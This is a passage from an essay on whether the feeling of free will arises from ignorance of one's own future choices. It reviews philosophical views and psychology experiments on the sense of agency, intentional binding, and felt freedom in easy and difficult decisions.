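Suppose a completely reliable friend tells Tamsin that she will go to bed. She believes it, but has not decided to. The views give different answers about her:

| View | Can she still deliberate? | Does staying up still seem open to her? |
|---|---|---|
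| Hampshire and Hart | No, and she implies that going to bed will be partly involuntary | Not discussed |
| Kapitan | Only if the friend's forecast slips her mind | Only if the forecast slips her mind |
| Levi | No | Not discussed, but it is not an available option |
| Hájek | Yes | Not discussed, but she is able to do it |
| Velleman | Yes | Yes, if she thinks that expecting to stay up would make her do it |
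| Fernandes, for the ignorance account | No | No |

Velleman's view and the ignorance account agree about Luther. On Velleman's view, he had no epistemic freedom to recant if he knew that his conscience would have stopped him whatever he expected. On the ignorance account, recanting was not a serious possibility for him. The Predictor doesn't distinguish the two views, since its owners have neither ignorance of their choices nor epistemic freedom. Tamsin's case does, because she feels a real pull toward the book and also knows what she will do.

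When I imagine being Tamsin, I find it hard to know what I will choose and still feel free. If I seriously consider choosing the book, I have begun to doubt my friend, and if I don't doubt my friend, I am only waiting to see myself get up. This favours the ignorance account, but only slightly, because certainty also ends the weighing, and that could be why the feeling of freedom goes.

The modest ignorance account also makes an odd prediction about people who are almost certain. If an option seems open whenever it is a serious possibility, the book should seem as open to Tamsin when she gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance as when she gives it an even chance, and stop seeming open only when she has no doubt left. A more natural expectation is that the impression of openness fades as she becomes surer, and people's ratings of their freedom in easy choices bear on whether it does.

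None of these views predicts that being certain of a choice will weaken the sense of being its source. Velleman and Kapitan try to explain why options seem open, and Luther and Descartes suggest that people can be entirely sure what they will choose and regard the choice as more their own because of that certainty.

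## How the sense of agency differs from uncertainty about what one will do

When a diner raises her hand to call the waiter, she knows what her arm is about to do and experiences the movement as her own. Psychologists explain this sense of agency mostly by what people foresee or intend, so it seems to depend on something close to knowledge. The feeling of free will could still come from not knowing one's future choices, because people can foresee a movement and its effects as they act even if, a moment earlier, they had no idea what they would decide to do.

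### Predicting the effects of a movement

The most influential explanation, the *comparator model*, comes from research on how the brain controls movement. Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025), in *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*, explain it with the example of switching on a light:

1. The person has a goal, which is to see the light come on.
2. Her brain works out a command to her muscles that should achieve this, such as one for pressing the switch.
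3. It sends the command and keeps a copy.
4. From the copy, it predicts what she will perceive when she has moved.
5. She presses the switch and sees what happens.
6. Her brain compares what she sees with the prediction.

If a person flips a switch and the result matches what her brain predicted, she feels that she turned on the light. The feeling weakens as the match gets worse. The brain would need such predictions even if they produced no feeling, because, as *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* points out, a system that only waited for feedback would be slow to correct its errors.

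*From action intentions to action effects* (Chambon, Sidarus and Haggard, 2014) reviews the evidence for the model. In a typical experiment, people move a joystick and watch a virtual hand on a screen. When experimenters rotate the virtual hand's movement, people are more likely to say that somebody else is making it. Delaying the image has a similar effect.

The brain can make the prediction in step 4 only once it has a command to copy, so it makes none while the diner is hesitating between pizza and pasta. When she has settled on pasta and starts to speak, it predicts that she will hear herself say "pasta". If she heard "pizza" instead, she would have failed to foresee her own order, yet she would hardly feel that it was up to her. The comparator model therefore does not explain why both dishes seemed open to her, but it does count against explaining her sense of *acting* by ignorance of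 what she will do.

Schreiner and colleagues doubt that the prediction matters. They think the brain compares what happens with the person's *goal*. People usually issue commands that they predict will achieve their goals, so the two theories usually agree. The researchers looked for cases where the theories disagree. In each of two experiments, 16 people moved a pen across a tablet to hit a target on a screen. A cloth hid their arms, and they couldn't see the cursor. The target then turned green for a hit or red for a miss, but the colour was sometimes false. People rated how responsible they felt for the colour, from 0 to 100.

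People rated their agency high whenever the target turned green and lower whenever it turned red, whether or not their movement was right. In the second experiment, the distance by which they missed made no discernible difference to the ratings, even when it was more than the width of the target. On the comparator model, by contrast, a person whose movement was wrong should predict a miss, and should feel little agency if the target turns green.

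The result could also reflect people's willingness to take credit for success, which Schreiner and colleagues say they can't rule out. They also didn't establish whether people noticed their bad shots. On either theory, though, the sense of agency needs a goal or a prediction that is settled before the movement, so someone who had no idea what she was trying to do could not have it.

### Inferring that one's thought caused the act

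The psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley think that the feeling comes from interpreting one's own behaviour, much as one interprets a collision between billiard balls. In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), they ask the reader to imagine watching a tree on a windless day. You think that a certain branch is about to move, and it does. After this has happened a few times, you would probably feel that you were moving it. Wegner and Wheatley claim that people are in the same position with their own arms and legs, because they think of a movement, observe it and conclude that the thought caused it.

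Wegner and Wheatley propose three conditions under which people conclude that a thought of theirs caused their act. The thought must come shortly before the act and be consistent with it, and the person must not notice any other likely cause. They give two rough estimates of "shortly before", within about three seconds and within about thirty. Planning something days ahead adds little to the feeling of having willed it unless the plan comes back to mind just before the act. This implies that a diner who has known all week that she will order the pasta should feel that she willed her order about as much as one who decided a second ago, provided both are thinking of pasta as they order.

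Wegner and Wheatley tested the first condition on 51 students. Each student was paired with an assistant posing as another student, and both rested their fingertips on a small board fixed to a computer mouse. Together they moved a cursor over a picture of about 50 toys, stopping every half minute or so. The student heard words through headphones, supposedly as a distraction. On four trials the assistant, following secret instructions, forced the cursor to stop on a particular toy, and the student heard its name before or after the stop.

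Students rated the stops on a scale from 0 ("I allowed the stop to happen") to 100 ("I intended to make the stop"), as Shepherd (2015) reports in *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility*. For a forced stop on the swan, the average rating was 60 when students heard "swan" five seconds before the stop and 44 when they heard it 30 seconds before. When the confederate left the stopping to them, the average was 56.

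The word raised the rating by 16 points, but students took considerable credit for the forced stops even when the word came much too early, perhaps because their fingers were on the board and they were expecting to stop anyway. A later study by Wegner and two colleagues removed that ambiguity. People looked in a mirror while someone behind them put gloved arms through the sleeves of their smock and made gestures. Those who heard each gesture announced beforehand rated how much they controlled and willed the arms' movements at 3.00 out of 7, compared with 2.05 for those who heard nothing. Both ratings were below the middle of the scale, and everyone knew that the arms were somebody else's.

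Wegner took such results to show that the experience of willing an action is an illusion. Shepherd replies that they show only that the experience can be wrong, as vision sometimes is despite being mostly accurate. Shepherd prefers an account in which the brain weighs many cues, including intentions, motor commands and what the person sees, and usually arrives at the right answer.

On Wegner's theory, not knowing what one will do can't produce the feeling of free will, because a person who has no idea what she is about to do has no thought that she could see as the cause of her action. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Mind's Self-Portrait* describes his example of a patient, awake under local anaesthetic, whose hand moved when a surgeon stimulated the brain. The movement looked purposeful, but the patient said, "I didn't do that, you did that."

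On this theory, ignorance of *causes* does strengthen the feeling of will, because of the third condition. Wegner and Wheatley suggest that people who know they eat potato chips compulsively may feel less will in eating a bag, even if they thought about eating it beforehand. In a study by Wegner and a colleague, students answered easy questions by pressing keys, believing that they were sensing the tiny finger movements of a partner who had also heard the questions. In fact, the partner had heard nothing. The students answered 87% of the questions correctly, yet they attributed 37% of the influence on the answers to the partner. So believing in a cause that doesn't exist can weaken the feeling of will, and overlooking a real cause should strengthen it, which fits Spinoza's view.

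### Judging when an action and its effect happened

People's ratings of their own control may reflect what they think they ought to say, so researchers also use an indirect measure. In 2002 Patrick Haggard and colleagues asked people to watch a fast-moving clock hand, press a key and report where the hand was when they pressed it. When the press caused a tone, people judged the press to be later than when there was no tone. They also judged the tone to be earlier than a tone that played without a key press. The action and its result seemed closer together in time, which is called *intentional binding*. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger move, the two seemed further apart.

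Researchers have used binding as a sign of the sense of agency ever since, but it may be a sign of perceived causation instead. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* cites evidence that the effect occurs whenever people take one event to cause another, even with intention held constant. According to *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling*, the effect disappeared in one study when people were led to believe that the two events had no causal connection. This is a problem for using binding to measure agency, because a person can believe that one billiard ball moved another without feeling that she did anything.

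Binding also doesn't always match the sense of agency people report. *Intentional binding decreases during learning* found that binding decreased as people learned a task, although people who perform better generally report a stronger sense of agency. *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism*, a 2026 review, warns that the two kinds of measure may not capture the same thing.

Binding may still be connected with free will. *On the Foundations of Beliefs in Free Will* found that people believed in free will more strongly when their intended actions and the effects seemed closer together in time. But this finding concerns a general belief in free will, not the feeling of it.

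### More keys to choose from

Barlas and Obhi (2013), in *Freedom, choice, and the sense of agency*, used binding to ask whether having more options strengthens the sense of agency. They analysed data from 23 students, who pressed a key whenever they liked and heard a tone a fifth of a second later. In some blocks of trials the students had to press one particular key, in others they could press any of three, and in others any of seven. All the keys produced the same tone. The average judgments work out as follows, in milliseconds:

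| Keys allowed | Key press seemed later by | Tone seemed earlier by | Total binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 23 | −11 (it seemed later) | 12 |
| Three | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Seven | 47 | 20 | 67 |

Total binding rose with the number of keys, as Barlas and Obhi had predicted. But only the difference between one key and seven was statistically significant, and only in a one-sided test. The usual two-sided test would have narrowly missed the threshold. The perceived time of the key press also didn't follow the pattern in the totals, since it shifted least with three keys.

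In this experiment, ignorance and the sense of agency come closest to occurring together. A student with one key knew which she would press, while a student with seven, who was told to avoid fixed patterns, often didn't. But the student with seven keys also had more options and had to do more of the selecting herself. Barlas and Obhi favour explanations based on these other differences. One is that several possible movements compete in the brain, and the selected movement becomes more strongly active than a movement with no competitors. To test whether ignorance matters, researchers could let students choose any of the seven keys well before each trial and then press it. If the binding remained as strong, not knowing which key they would press couldn't explain it.

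Barlas and Obhi did not ask the students how much control they felt, but they mention a 2010 study by Dorit Wenke and colleagues that did. People in that study reported more control when they could choose freely between two actions on 75% of trials than when they could do so on 25%.

### How easily the action comes

In Wenke's study, people pressed a left or right key when they saw an arrow, and a coloured patch then appeared. Just before the arrow, the experimenters flashed another arrow too briefly for anyone to notice. When the hidden arrow pointed the same way as their response, people responded faster and later said they had more control over the colours that followed. They did not have more control, because the colours were equally predictable whether or not the hidden arrow matched the response.

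Chambon and Haggard tested whether people feel more control because they notice that they responded quickly. They lengthened the gap before the visible arrow, which reverses the effect on speed, so that a matching hidden arrow slows people down. People still reported more control after a matching arrow, though they were slower and made more errors. Chambon and colleagues conclude that the ease of selecting an action contributes to the sense of agency before the action takes place. They suggest that this ease is a useful guide because people who readily know what to do can usually bring about what they want.

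The effect is not very robust. *Modulation of Reaction Times and Sense of Agency via Subliminal Priming* (2020) tested 38 people, some with functional movement disorders, using hidden arrows and found no significant difference in their ratings of control (p = 0.36).

Difficulty in choosing what to do also has a small effect on the sense of agency in studies that compare it with an actual loss of control. In *Investigating the Prospective Sense of Agency*, Sidarus, Vuorre and colleagues (2017) had students play a computer game in which they moved a box with a mouse to catch some falling objects and avoid others. After each 30-second game, the students rated their control on a scale from "No Control" to "Full Control". In some games the researchers made it harder to see what to do, and in some they made the box stray from the mouse's movements.

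Covering the screen with visual noise lowered the ratings by 9 percentage points when the box moved properly. Using similar shades of grey to make the objects hard to tell apart lowered them by 3 points, but made no difference when the box strayed. Surrounding each target letter with misleading letters lowered them by 5 to 7 points, though largely because students thought they had played worse. Making the box stray lowered them by 31 to 50 points.

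Of these, the grey objects come closest to creating uncertainty about what to do, since a player who couldn't tell a target from a decoy didn't know whether to go for it. Ratings in these games were slightly lower, whereas they should have been higher if uncertainty strengthened the sense of agency. However, players could avoid the difficult objects, and Sidarus and colleagues note that the experiment doesn't show how being unsure about a particular decision affects the sense of agency.

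Choosing among seven equally good keys isn't difficult, so Barlas and Obhi's result doesn't conflict with the other findings, though it may seem to. The seven keys only leave a person's response open, whereas a hidden arrow or a misleading letter pushes her toward the wrong one. Uncertainty might therefore accompany a strong sense of agency when it comes from freedom to pick, and a weak one when it comes from conflict about which response is right.

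### Choices that seem earlier than they were

People may even be wrong about when they stopped being uncertain. In *A Simple Task Uncovers a Postdictive Illusion of Choice* (2016), the psychologists Adam Bear and Paul Bloom showed people five white circles and asked them to choose one in their heads before one turned red. The delay ranged from a twentieth of a second to one second. People then reported whether they had chosen the red circle, chosen another, or not had time to choose.

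In *What Neuroscience Says about Free Will*, an article for Scientific American, Bear describes an experiment in which people tried to choose one of five circles before a computer turned one red at random. People who really had chosen beforehand should have matched the red circle 20% of the time. When the circle turned red very quickly, people who said they had chosen in time reported a match more than 30% of the time. With longer delays the figure fell to about 20%, so they weren't simply claiming matches they hadn't made. The bias also appeared in an experiment with two options, and among people who were highly confident of their choices.

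Bear and Bloom think that the colour change influenced people's choice before they were aware of the change, and that they then experienced the choice as having come first. This need not happen often to produce these numbers. If the red circle determined the choice on one trial in eight and had no influence on the others, people would report a match 30% of the time.

Later studies reproduced the effect, but only under some conditions. *A reexamination of postdiction within a free-choice task* (Mizuhara, Muto and Nittono, 2019) found it at delays of 25 to 50 milliseconds but not at 17. In *The postdictive effect of choice reflects the modulation of attention on choice* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), 25 people saw two circles change colour at once, so that neither attracted more attention than the other, and the effect vanished. In a second experiment, white bars flashed around one of the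 circles as the colours changed, and the effect returned only when the bars surrounded the red circle. A sudden change probably draws people's attention while they are still choosing, and they choose what they are attending to.

These people felt that they had made up their minds before they actually had. This shows that a person's impression of when she made a choice can be wrong by a fraction of a second, which matters when researchers use such impressions to time decisions in the brain. It matters much less when someone spends five minutes deciding what to order from a menu, because she still doesn't know her choice during that time. The participants also reported only which circle they had chosen, not whether the choice had felt free or up to them.

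### Movements that feel foreign

People with an anarchic or alien hand don't foresee its movements, yet they don't feel that they are making them. If not foreseeing a movement made it seem like one's own, their sense of agency over the hand should be unusually strong. Wegner and Wheatley describe a woman whose left hand groped for nearby objects, picked at her clothes and grasped her throat while she slept. She never denied that the hand was hers, but she spoke of it as if it were an independent being.

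The woman with the alien hand could foresee some of what it would do, so she slept with the arm tied down. Her expectation didn't make the hand's movements feel like her own. She expected them from having seen them before, as a nurse might have. This is self-prediction, whereas the prediction in the comparator model comes from the brain's own command to move. Her case is also a problem for Wegner's theory, since she could presumably have thought "it is going to grab that cup" just before it did, without feeling that she had moved the hand. Wegner and Wheatley acknowledge a similar difficulty about sneezes, and suggest that people learn that some kinds of behaviour normally happen without prior thought.

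Delusions of control in schizophrenia also show that the sense of agency differs from knowing what one will do. A patient with such a delusion makes an ordinary movement but believes that an outside force is making it. According to *A new comparator account of auditory verbal hallucinations*, the comparator model attributes this to a fault in predicting the movement's effects. The patient may have intended the movement, but without the usual prediction has no feeling of having started it. In a study that Wegner and Wheatley cite, patients with these delusions were worse than other people with schizophrenia at correcting their errors in a video game when they couldn't see the results. One would expect this if they lacked an internal prediction to check their movements against.

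On this explanation, a patient could know that he is about to pick up a cup, because he has decided to, and still feel that something else is moving his arm. He lacks only the automatic, normally unnoticed forecast of how the movement will look and feel. Hearing voices may work similarly. Wegner and Wheatley describe the suggestion that a thought can seem to come from somebody else when it doesn't fit what the person is trying to think, such as "Eat the wax fruit" in a conversation about the weather. Most people have unexpected, irrelevant thoughts without attributing them to anyone else, so the mismatch is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

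### Four combinations

The sense of agency can be strong or weak whether or not a person knows what she is about to do:

| | She knows what she will do | She doesn't know what she will do |
|---|---|---|
| Strong sense of agency | She signs her name on a form | A footballer taking a penalty picks a corner during her run-up, and the ball goes where she aims it |
| Weak sense of agency | Her leg kicks when a doctor taps her knee, as she knew it would | Her anarchic hand takes something from a neighbour's plate |

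Only the footballer clearly feels both that her options are open and that the act is hers. The woman signing her name has little doubt about what she will write, and it probably doesn't occur to her to write anything else. The patient doesn't know what her hand will do next, but its possible movements aren't options for her, because her decisions don't control it.

The two experiences also come at different times. The footballer's uncertainty is greatest before she picks a corner and is over when she kicks, while her sense of agency depends largely on what happens after that. If she aims for the left corner and the ball flies to the right, she will feel less responsible for where it went. On the comparator model, this is because she predicted something else, and on Schreiner and colleagues' view, it is because she wanted something else. But her choice of corner will have seemed just as open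 as she ran up.

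## What experiments show about when choices feel free

If both corners seem open to the footballer because she can't tell which one she will aim for, then, other things being equal, a choice should feel freer the less the chooser can tell what she will choose. In *Functional Freedom*, Lau and Hiemisch (2017) compare choosing between a tasty-looking apple and a rotten one with choosing between giving the main speech at a conference and going sailing with a long-missed friend who is free only that weekend. Anyone offered the apples knows at once which she will take, but someone choosing between the speech and the sailing trip may not know for days, so that choice should feel freer.

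On a strong ignorance account, people should feel freer as their doubt about what they will choose grows. On the modest version that Fernandes favours, people in mild doubt should feel as free as people in severe doubt. Psychologists have often found that people feel *less* free as their doubt grows, and neither version gives any reason to expect this.

### Good results and easy decisions

Lau, Hiemisch and Baumeister (2015), in *The experience of freedom in decisions*, compared two models of what makes people feel free. In the process model, which they drew mainly from philosophy, the feeling depends on how a person chooses, for example whether she has many options, has conflicting reasons or must make an effort to decide. In the outcome model, it depends on the good results she expects from the decision or has already obtained.

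In six experiments, Lau and colleagues varied features of both kinds and measured how free people felt. The table summarizes the results and adds a last column on whether each change would increase outcome ignorance, which the researchers did not measure.

| What changed | Effect on felt freedom | Would the chooser be less able to tell what she will choose? |
|---|---|---|
| Two equally good options, not two equally bad ones | Higher | No |
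| A good result, not a bad one | Higher | No |
| An easier decision | Higher | No, usually more able |
| More options | Generally none, or lower | Usually |
| More conflict among reasons | Generally none, or lower | Yes |
| A more complex decision | Generally none, or lower | Usually |
| More uncertainty | Generally none, or lower | It depends what the uncertainty is about |
| A chance to put off the decision | Generally none, or lower | Slightly, because it adds an option |
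| More effort in choosing | Generally none, or lower | Not by itself |

The comparison between good and bad pairs is the most informative. People felt freer choosing between two good options than between two bad ones, although a diner who likes two desserts equally is no better at predicting her choice than one who dislikes both equally. So something besides ignorance affects how free people say they feel. But because ignorance is the same in both cases, the comparison doesn't rule out that it also has an effect.

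The results for conflict are more directly relevant to ignorance of one's own choice, because conflicting reasons make that choice harder to foresee. If this difficulty strongly increased felt freedom, the effect should have appeared in those results. The results for uncertainty are harder to interpret. Baumeister, Lau and colleagues (2018), in *On the Necessity of Consciousness for Sophisticated Human Action*, describe it as uncertainty about the future outcome, which may mean not knowing what an option will lead to. Jill, the physician with three drugs, had that kind of uncertainty but could still foresee her choice.

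Baumeister and colleagues summarize the experiments as showing that people felt freest when they got a good result with little effort. The researchers think free choice should be slow, effortful and difficult, and they suggest that laypeople may misunderstand it. The results could equally mean that theorists are wrong about which features make a choice free. Lau later began a project to find out why the theories and the feeling differ. The German research funder DFG's description of the project, *Finding causes for the dissociation of subjective and theoretical freedom in decisions*, says that the theories would probably need revising if attempts to reconcile them with the feeling failed.

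Lau suggested that a difficult choice feels free only to someone who feels competent to make it. If so, not knowing what one will choose may add to the feeling of freedom without the effect showing up in the experiments. A person who can't tell whether she will give the speech or go sailing may also feel that she is bad at deciding, and that feeling could cancel any sense of freedom her uncertainty contributes.

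### Decisions that seem more open but feel less free

Lau and his colleagues then asked whether people notice that a difficult decision is open. Research Outreach's *Do we feel free when we make hard decisions?* (2021), an article made with Lau's team, describes an experiment in which people read about three children's homes and chose which should receive a donation. The researchers varied how much the information about the homes conflicted.

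People felt freest when there was no conflict. But as conflict increased, they judged the decision to be more open, less predictable and more self-determined. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the study with people in the United States and Germany. Replying to a reviewer of their paper, Lau and Hiemisch concluded that people seem to recognize when a decision's structure leaves the choice open, but don't associate this with feeling free.

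Conflict makes people less able to foresee their choice and also makes the decision seem more open to them. This is the most favourable result for the ignorance account. If the account is meant to explain only the experience of open options, its prediction was in the right direction.

This support is weaker than it looks, however. Calling a decision unpredictable is close to calling it open, so the two ratings may have risen together because the words have similar meanings. People may also have been reporting a judgement about that kind of decision rather than how the options seemed to them as they chose. Finally, conflict makes a choice harder to foresee, but it also gives a person more to weigh, so the Blums could attribute the added openness to the weighing.

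The self-determination rating also needs careful interpretation. Lau and Hiemisch explain self-determination as having to figure out the decision by oneself. The woman with the two phone contracts has to work out by herself which is cheaper, but that doesn't mean she feels like the source of the answer.

### Close calls

Earlier research had produced similar results about conflict. Nahmias and colleagues found little research on whether ordinary people feel freer in close calls or in confident decisions, but most of it suggested that they feel freer when they are confident.

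The oldest study was Honoria Wells's *The Phenomenology of Acts of Choice*, from 1927. Wells and five other trained observers learned the tastes of eight liquids with nonsense names. Over hundreds of trials, they chose between two liquids at a time, drank one and immediately described everything they had noticed while choosing. When the two were about equally attractive or unattractive, they tended to report discomfort and confusion, and one described "a great feeling of impotence". They felt more in control when they became confident about what they wanted.

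Wells's subjects were a poor sample, six people who had studied theories of the will, and their descriptions changed as the trials went on. At first they mostly described thoughts and desires arriving, with the choice following more or less automatically. After Wells told them to look out for something they had been missing, they began to report an experience of "self-activity", a term they knew from the literature. Wells compared this to learning to see through a microscope. Nahmias and colleagues point out that objects under a microscope are there whether or not anyone can pick them out, but it isn't clear that the same is true of an experience people have to learn to notice.

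In 1988 the psychologist Malcolm Westcott published surveys in which people rated how free they felt in seven kinds of situation. Deciding between two important and apparently equal options got the lowest rating. Taking steps toward a long-term goal, using a skill and having no responsibilities got the highest. Other researchers had people read about someone making a decision and judge how free that person was. In some of these studies, people judged someone who followed a clear preference to be freer than someone who chose between nearly equal alternatives.

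Descartes, who called indifference the lowest grade of freedom, would have expected these results. But Westcott asked about freedom in a very broad sense, and someone enjoying a day without responsibilities may not be choosing anything. The participants in the last group of studies rated somebody else, so they may have relied on their ideas about freedom rather than on what choosing feels like.

### A forced card

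Magicians try to make predictable choices feel free. In a *force*, the magician influences which card a spectator takes without the spectator noticing. Pailhès and Kuhn tested one of the simplest forces in *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions* (2020). The experimenter puts four cards face down in a row and asks someone to push one forward. Most magicians expect the person to push the third card from the left, which is easy for a right-handed person to reach.

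Pailhès and Kuhn tried this on 200 people in a university cafeteria, in two experiments. About 52% pushed the third card, compared with the 25% expected by chance. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who took the third card rated their choice about as free as those who took another. They also underestimated how common their choice was. In the first experiment, they guessed on average that 40% of others would take the third card, when 55% did.

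Someone who knows the trick can therefore predict a choice fairly well without the chooser feeling any less free. This is consistent with the ignorance account, which concerns what the chooser can foresee. The people who took the third card presumably couldn't foresee their choice any better than the others could. But Pailhès and Kuhn didn't ask about this, and people gave their ratings after choosing, when they knew which card they had taken.

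Changing the instructions affected people's choices more than their feeling of freedom. In the second experiment, 60% of the people asked to "push" a card took the third one, compared with 36% of those asked to "choose" a card and then push it. The people who heard "choose" also felt freer, which fits the strong ignorance account because their choices were less predictable. But the first experiment found no such difference in felt freedom, and the clearest difference in the second was that people who heard "choose" felt less restricted. That may be because being told to push a card sounds more like an order.

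People who avoided the third card typically said that they had thought of taking it and then changed their minds, so at one point they must have failed to foresee their final choice. They tended to rate that choice as more deliberate, but it didn't feel any freer to them.

### Spontaneous acts and instructed ones

Vierkant, Deutschländer and colleagues (2019), in *Responsibility Without Freedom?*, asked 133 people to rate eight short scenarios. The scenarios varied in whether a person deliberated or acted spontaneously, whether her options were identical or different, and whether the act mattered, such as signing a job contract, or didn't, such as taking a note. One group rated how free the act was, and the other rated how responsible the person was for it. People judged spontaneous acts to be somewhat freer than deliberated ones, but held the person more responsible for deliberated ones.

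If people feel free because they don't know what they will do, they should have more opportunity to feel free when they deliberate than when they act on the spur of the moment, because they spend longer not knowing. This account is about how things seem while one is choosing, so it doesn't matter that spontaneous acts may be harder to foresee the day before.

A person choosing among several identical sheets of paper has no reason to expect to take any particular one, so she knows as little as possible about which she will take. Vierkant and colleagues found no sign that people considered such choices more or less free than choices between different things. An earlier study by members of the same team even found slightly higher freedom ratings for choices between different options.

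All these ratings concern an imaginary person's act, so they show what people think freedom is like. Someone might consider a spontaneous act the clearest example of freedom because nothing seems to hold the person back, yet feel that her own options are most open when she hesitates.

In *Brain correlates of subjective freedom of choice* (2013), Elisa Filevich and colleagues scanned people's brains while they made choices. They first compared choosing a response with following an instruction, as laboratory studies usually do. They then used a task in which people could feel more or less free and reported how free they had felt. High ratings were associated with activity in a postcentral area, farther back in the brain than the areas researchers usually link to free action.

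People who follow an instruction know what they are about to do, as did the students who had only one key to press. If this knowledge were why they feel less free, one might expect the two comparisons to show some of the same brain activity. But a difference in where brain activity occurs is weak evidence about what causes a feeling. The study is better evidence against the common assumption that people feel free whenever an experimenter leaves the response up to them.

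### What people mean by "I could have chosen otherwise"

Nahmias and colleagues asked 96 philosophy students who had not yet studied free will to imagine or remember a tough decision and think "I could have chosen otherwise". They then asked what they had in mind. Of the students, 62% meant that they could have chosen otherwise only if something had been different, such as their desires or the considerations that came to mind. Another 35% meant that they could have done so even if everything had been exactly the same. The other 3% chose neither description.

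The researchers also had twelve people think aloud while choosing one of three apartments. These people mostly mentioned the features they liked and disliked.

Deery, Bedke and Nichols (2013), in *Phenomenal Abilities*, objected that the survey asked about a decision that was both past and difficult, and that students might not have understood the phrase about everything being the same. They asked people about a simple choice they were facing or imagining, such as steering a sled left or right at a fork, or giving 50 cents to one of two charities. People first rated whether it felt as if they could choose either option. Those who agreed then read an explanation of determinism and answered comprehension questions, with a second chance if they got one wrong. Finally, they rated whether, if determinism were true, their feeling would be mistaken or they couldn't really have chosen differently.

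People tended to think that the feeling of free will conflicts with determinism, with average ratings from 4.93 to 5.85 out of 7. Ratings showed no discernible difference between real and imaginary choices, or between choices with and without moral weight.

In the last experiment, people had to press one of two buttons, one of which paid a five-cent bonus. As before, people who felt they could choose either button tended to think that this conflicted with determinism (5.34). Another group agreed that they didn't know for sure which button paid the bonus, and then rated whether determinism would mean they had known. They tended to say no (2.66). Deery and colleagues conclude that feeling able to choose either button is not merely feeling ignorant.

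Honma and Inarimori rightly object that the experiment asked about the wrong kind of ignorance. But asking about ignorance of which button the person would press would probably have produced the same answer. Determinism doesn't imply that anyone knows in advance which button she will press, and most people would presumably see this. The experiment could then show that people mean more by "I can press either" than by "I don't know which I will press".

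Deery and colleagues found that people say their feeling of having open options conflicts with determinism. This result would count against the view that the feeling is only an awareness of not knowing what one will choose. It wouldn't count against the view that not knowing causes the feeling. Yudkowsky, for example, counts the chooser's uncertainty among the causes of a sensation that he thinks people misinterpret. If a view like his is right, people should report this conflict.

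Honma and Inarimori have two more general doubts about these experiments. People recalled their experience just after reading about determinism, which may have changed what they reported. And passing a short true-or-false test doesn't show that someone understands determinism. They cite a 2023 study in which Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues further questioned people who had passed a similar test. About 95% of one group agreed with at least one statement implying that beliefs and desires have no effects in a deterministic world, and about 95% of another group agreed with at least one implying that things would turn out the same way whatever happened beforehand.

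Honma and Inarimori's review, which covers research up to the end of 2025, finds that experiments on how deliberation feels are still rare, as Nahmias and colleagues had found earlier. Honma and Inarimori exclude the best-known brain studies, including the one in which Soon and colleagues predicted button presses, because the participants had no reasons to weigh. The surveys they accept cover only the sense that one can do otherwise, not the sense of being the source of one's choice.

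They also suspect that there is no single experience to describe. People may differ, and one person may feel differently about different choices. A minority of the people in the experiments by Deery and colleagues didn't agree that they could choose either option. Averages could hide a group of people for whom not knowing their future choices matters a great deal.

### Whether people think they are unpredictable

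In 2010 the psychologists Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler reported four experiments in *People believe they have more free will than others*. Participants regarded their own pasts and futures as less predictable in advance than those of their peers. They also thought that they had more paths open to them than their peers did, including bad ones, and that their intentions and desires did more to guide their actions.

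This is surprising because a person usually has much more evidence about herself than about anyone else. One explanation is that she sees her own decisions before she has settled them, but mostly learns of other people's afterwards. Lloyd and his wife at Josie's are an example.

Pronin and Kugler treated unpredictability as part of a belief in free will. They showed that people attribute it to themselves more readily than to others, along with open paths and effective intentions, so the three beliefs may simply occur together. Feeling free might even lead people to think they are unpredictable. The experiments also measured general beliefs about a person's life, not how someone felt while making a particular choice.

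### What ratings of freedom measure

A defender of the ignorance account can reply to Lau and colleagues that when people say they feel free, they may mean that they are getting what they want or that nobody is restricting them. A diner choosing between two excellent dishes would then report more freedom than a diner choosing between two awful ones, even if both were equally aware that they could order either.

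Pailhès and Kuhn had people rate how free they felt, along with three feelings that might contribute to it. The freedom rating correlated closely with feeling unrestricted (0.68) and feeling in control (0.53), but hardly at all with feeling that the choice was deliberate (0.14). Research Outreach describes a 2014 study in which Lau and a colleague offered some people a choice between the study they had signed up for and a much longer one that paid more. Others could take the longer study or leave, because the researchers had withdrawn the original one. The second group felt less free. They also had two options, but had lost one they might have wanted.

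The wording of the question also affects the result. *Bad is freer than good* reports five experiments in which people attributed more free will to bad actions and outcomes than to good ones, both in themselves and in others. Lau and colleagues, however, found that people felt freer with good outcomes. The two findings are compatible if feeling free partly reflects satisfaction and attributing free will partly reflects holding someone to account. Neither finding is necessarily strong evidence of whether the options seemed open.

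But if ratings of freedom don't measure the experience of open options, they can't support the ignorance account either, which leaves almost no evidence for or against it. The defence also doesn't explain why Wells's observers reported a loss of control in close choices, and not just dissatisfaction. If being unsure what one will do makes a choice seem less under one's control, ignorance may strengthen the sense of having open options while weakening the sense of control.

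Deery and colleagues did ask about open options, and their charity experiment includes a rough, unintended test of whether choices feel less open when they are easy to foresee. Some people chose between two charities for endangered trees, and others between a tree charity and a childhood cancer charity. The second choice was easy to foresee, since 90% of the people whose answers the researchers analysed chose the cancer charity. Yet before choosing, 43 of the 50 people in that group agreed that it felt as if they could choose either one, compared with 39 of 42 in the group with two tree charities.

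The difference is in the direction that the strong ignorance account predicts, but chance could easily have produced it. Most people seem to feel that they could choose an option even when they are very likely to reject it. The modest account is consistent with this, because giving to the trees may still have been a serious possibility for them. But, as with the Friday regular and her pizza, the statement may mean only that the money would go to the trees if they chose the trees.

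### How to vary self-prediction alone

None of these experiments changed how well people could predict their own choices while keeping everything else the same. Making the options more alike also makes the decision harder, and adding options gives people more to compare. The simplest way to avoid these side effects is to keep the options the same and tell people what they are going to choose.

Suppose researchers have people make several hundred choices between films and train a program to predict them. Each person then gets a new pair of films and is told how often the program has predicted her choices correctly. One group sees the program's forecast before choosing. A second group knows the program has made a forecast, but the forecast stays in a sealed envelope. Both groups are equally predictable and know it, but only the first knows the prediction.

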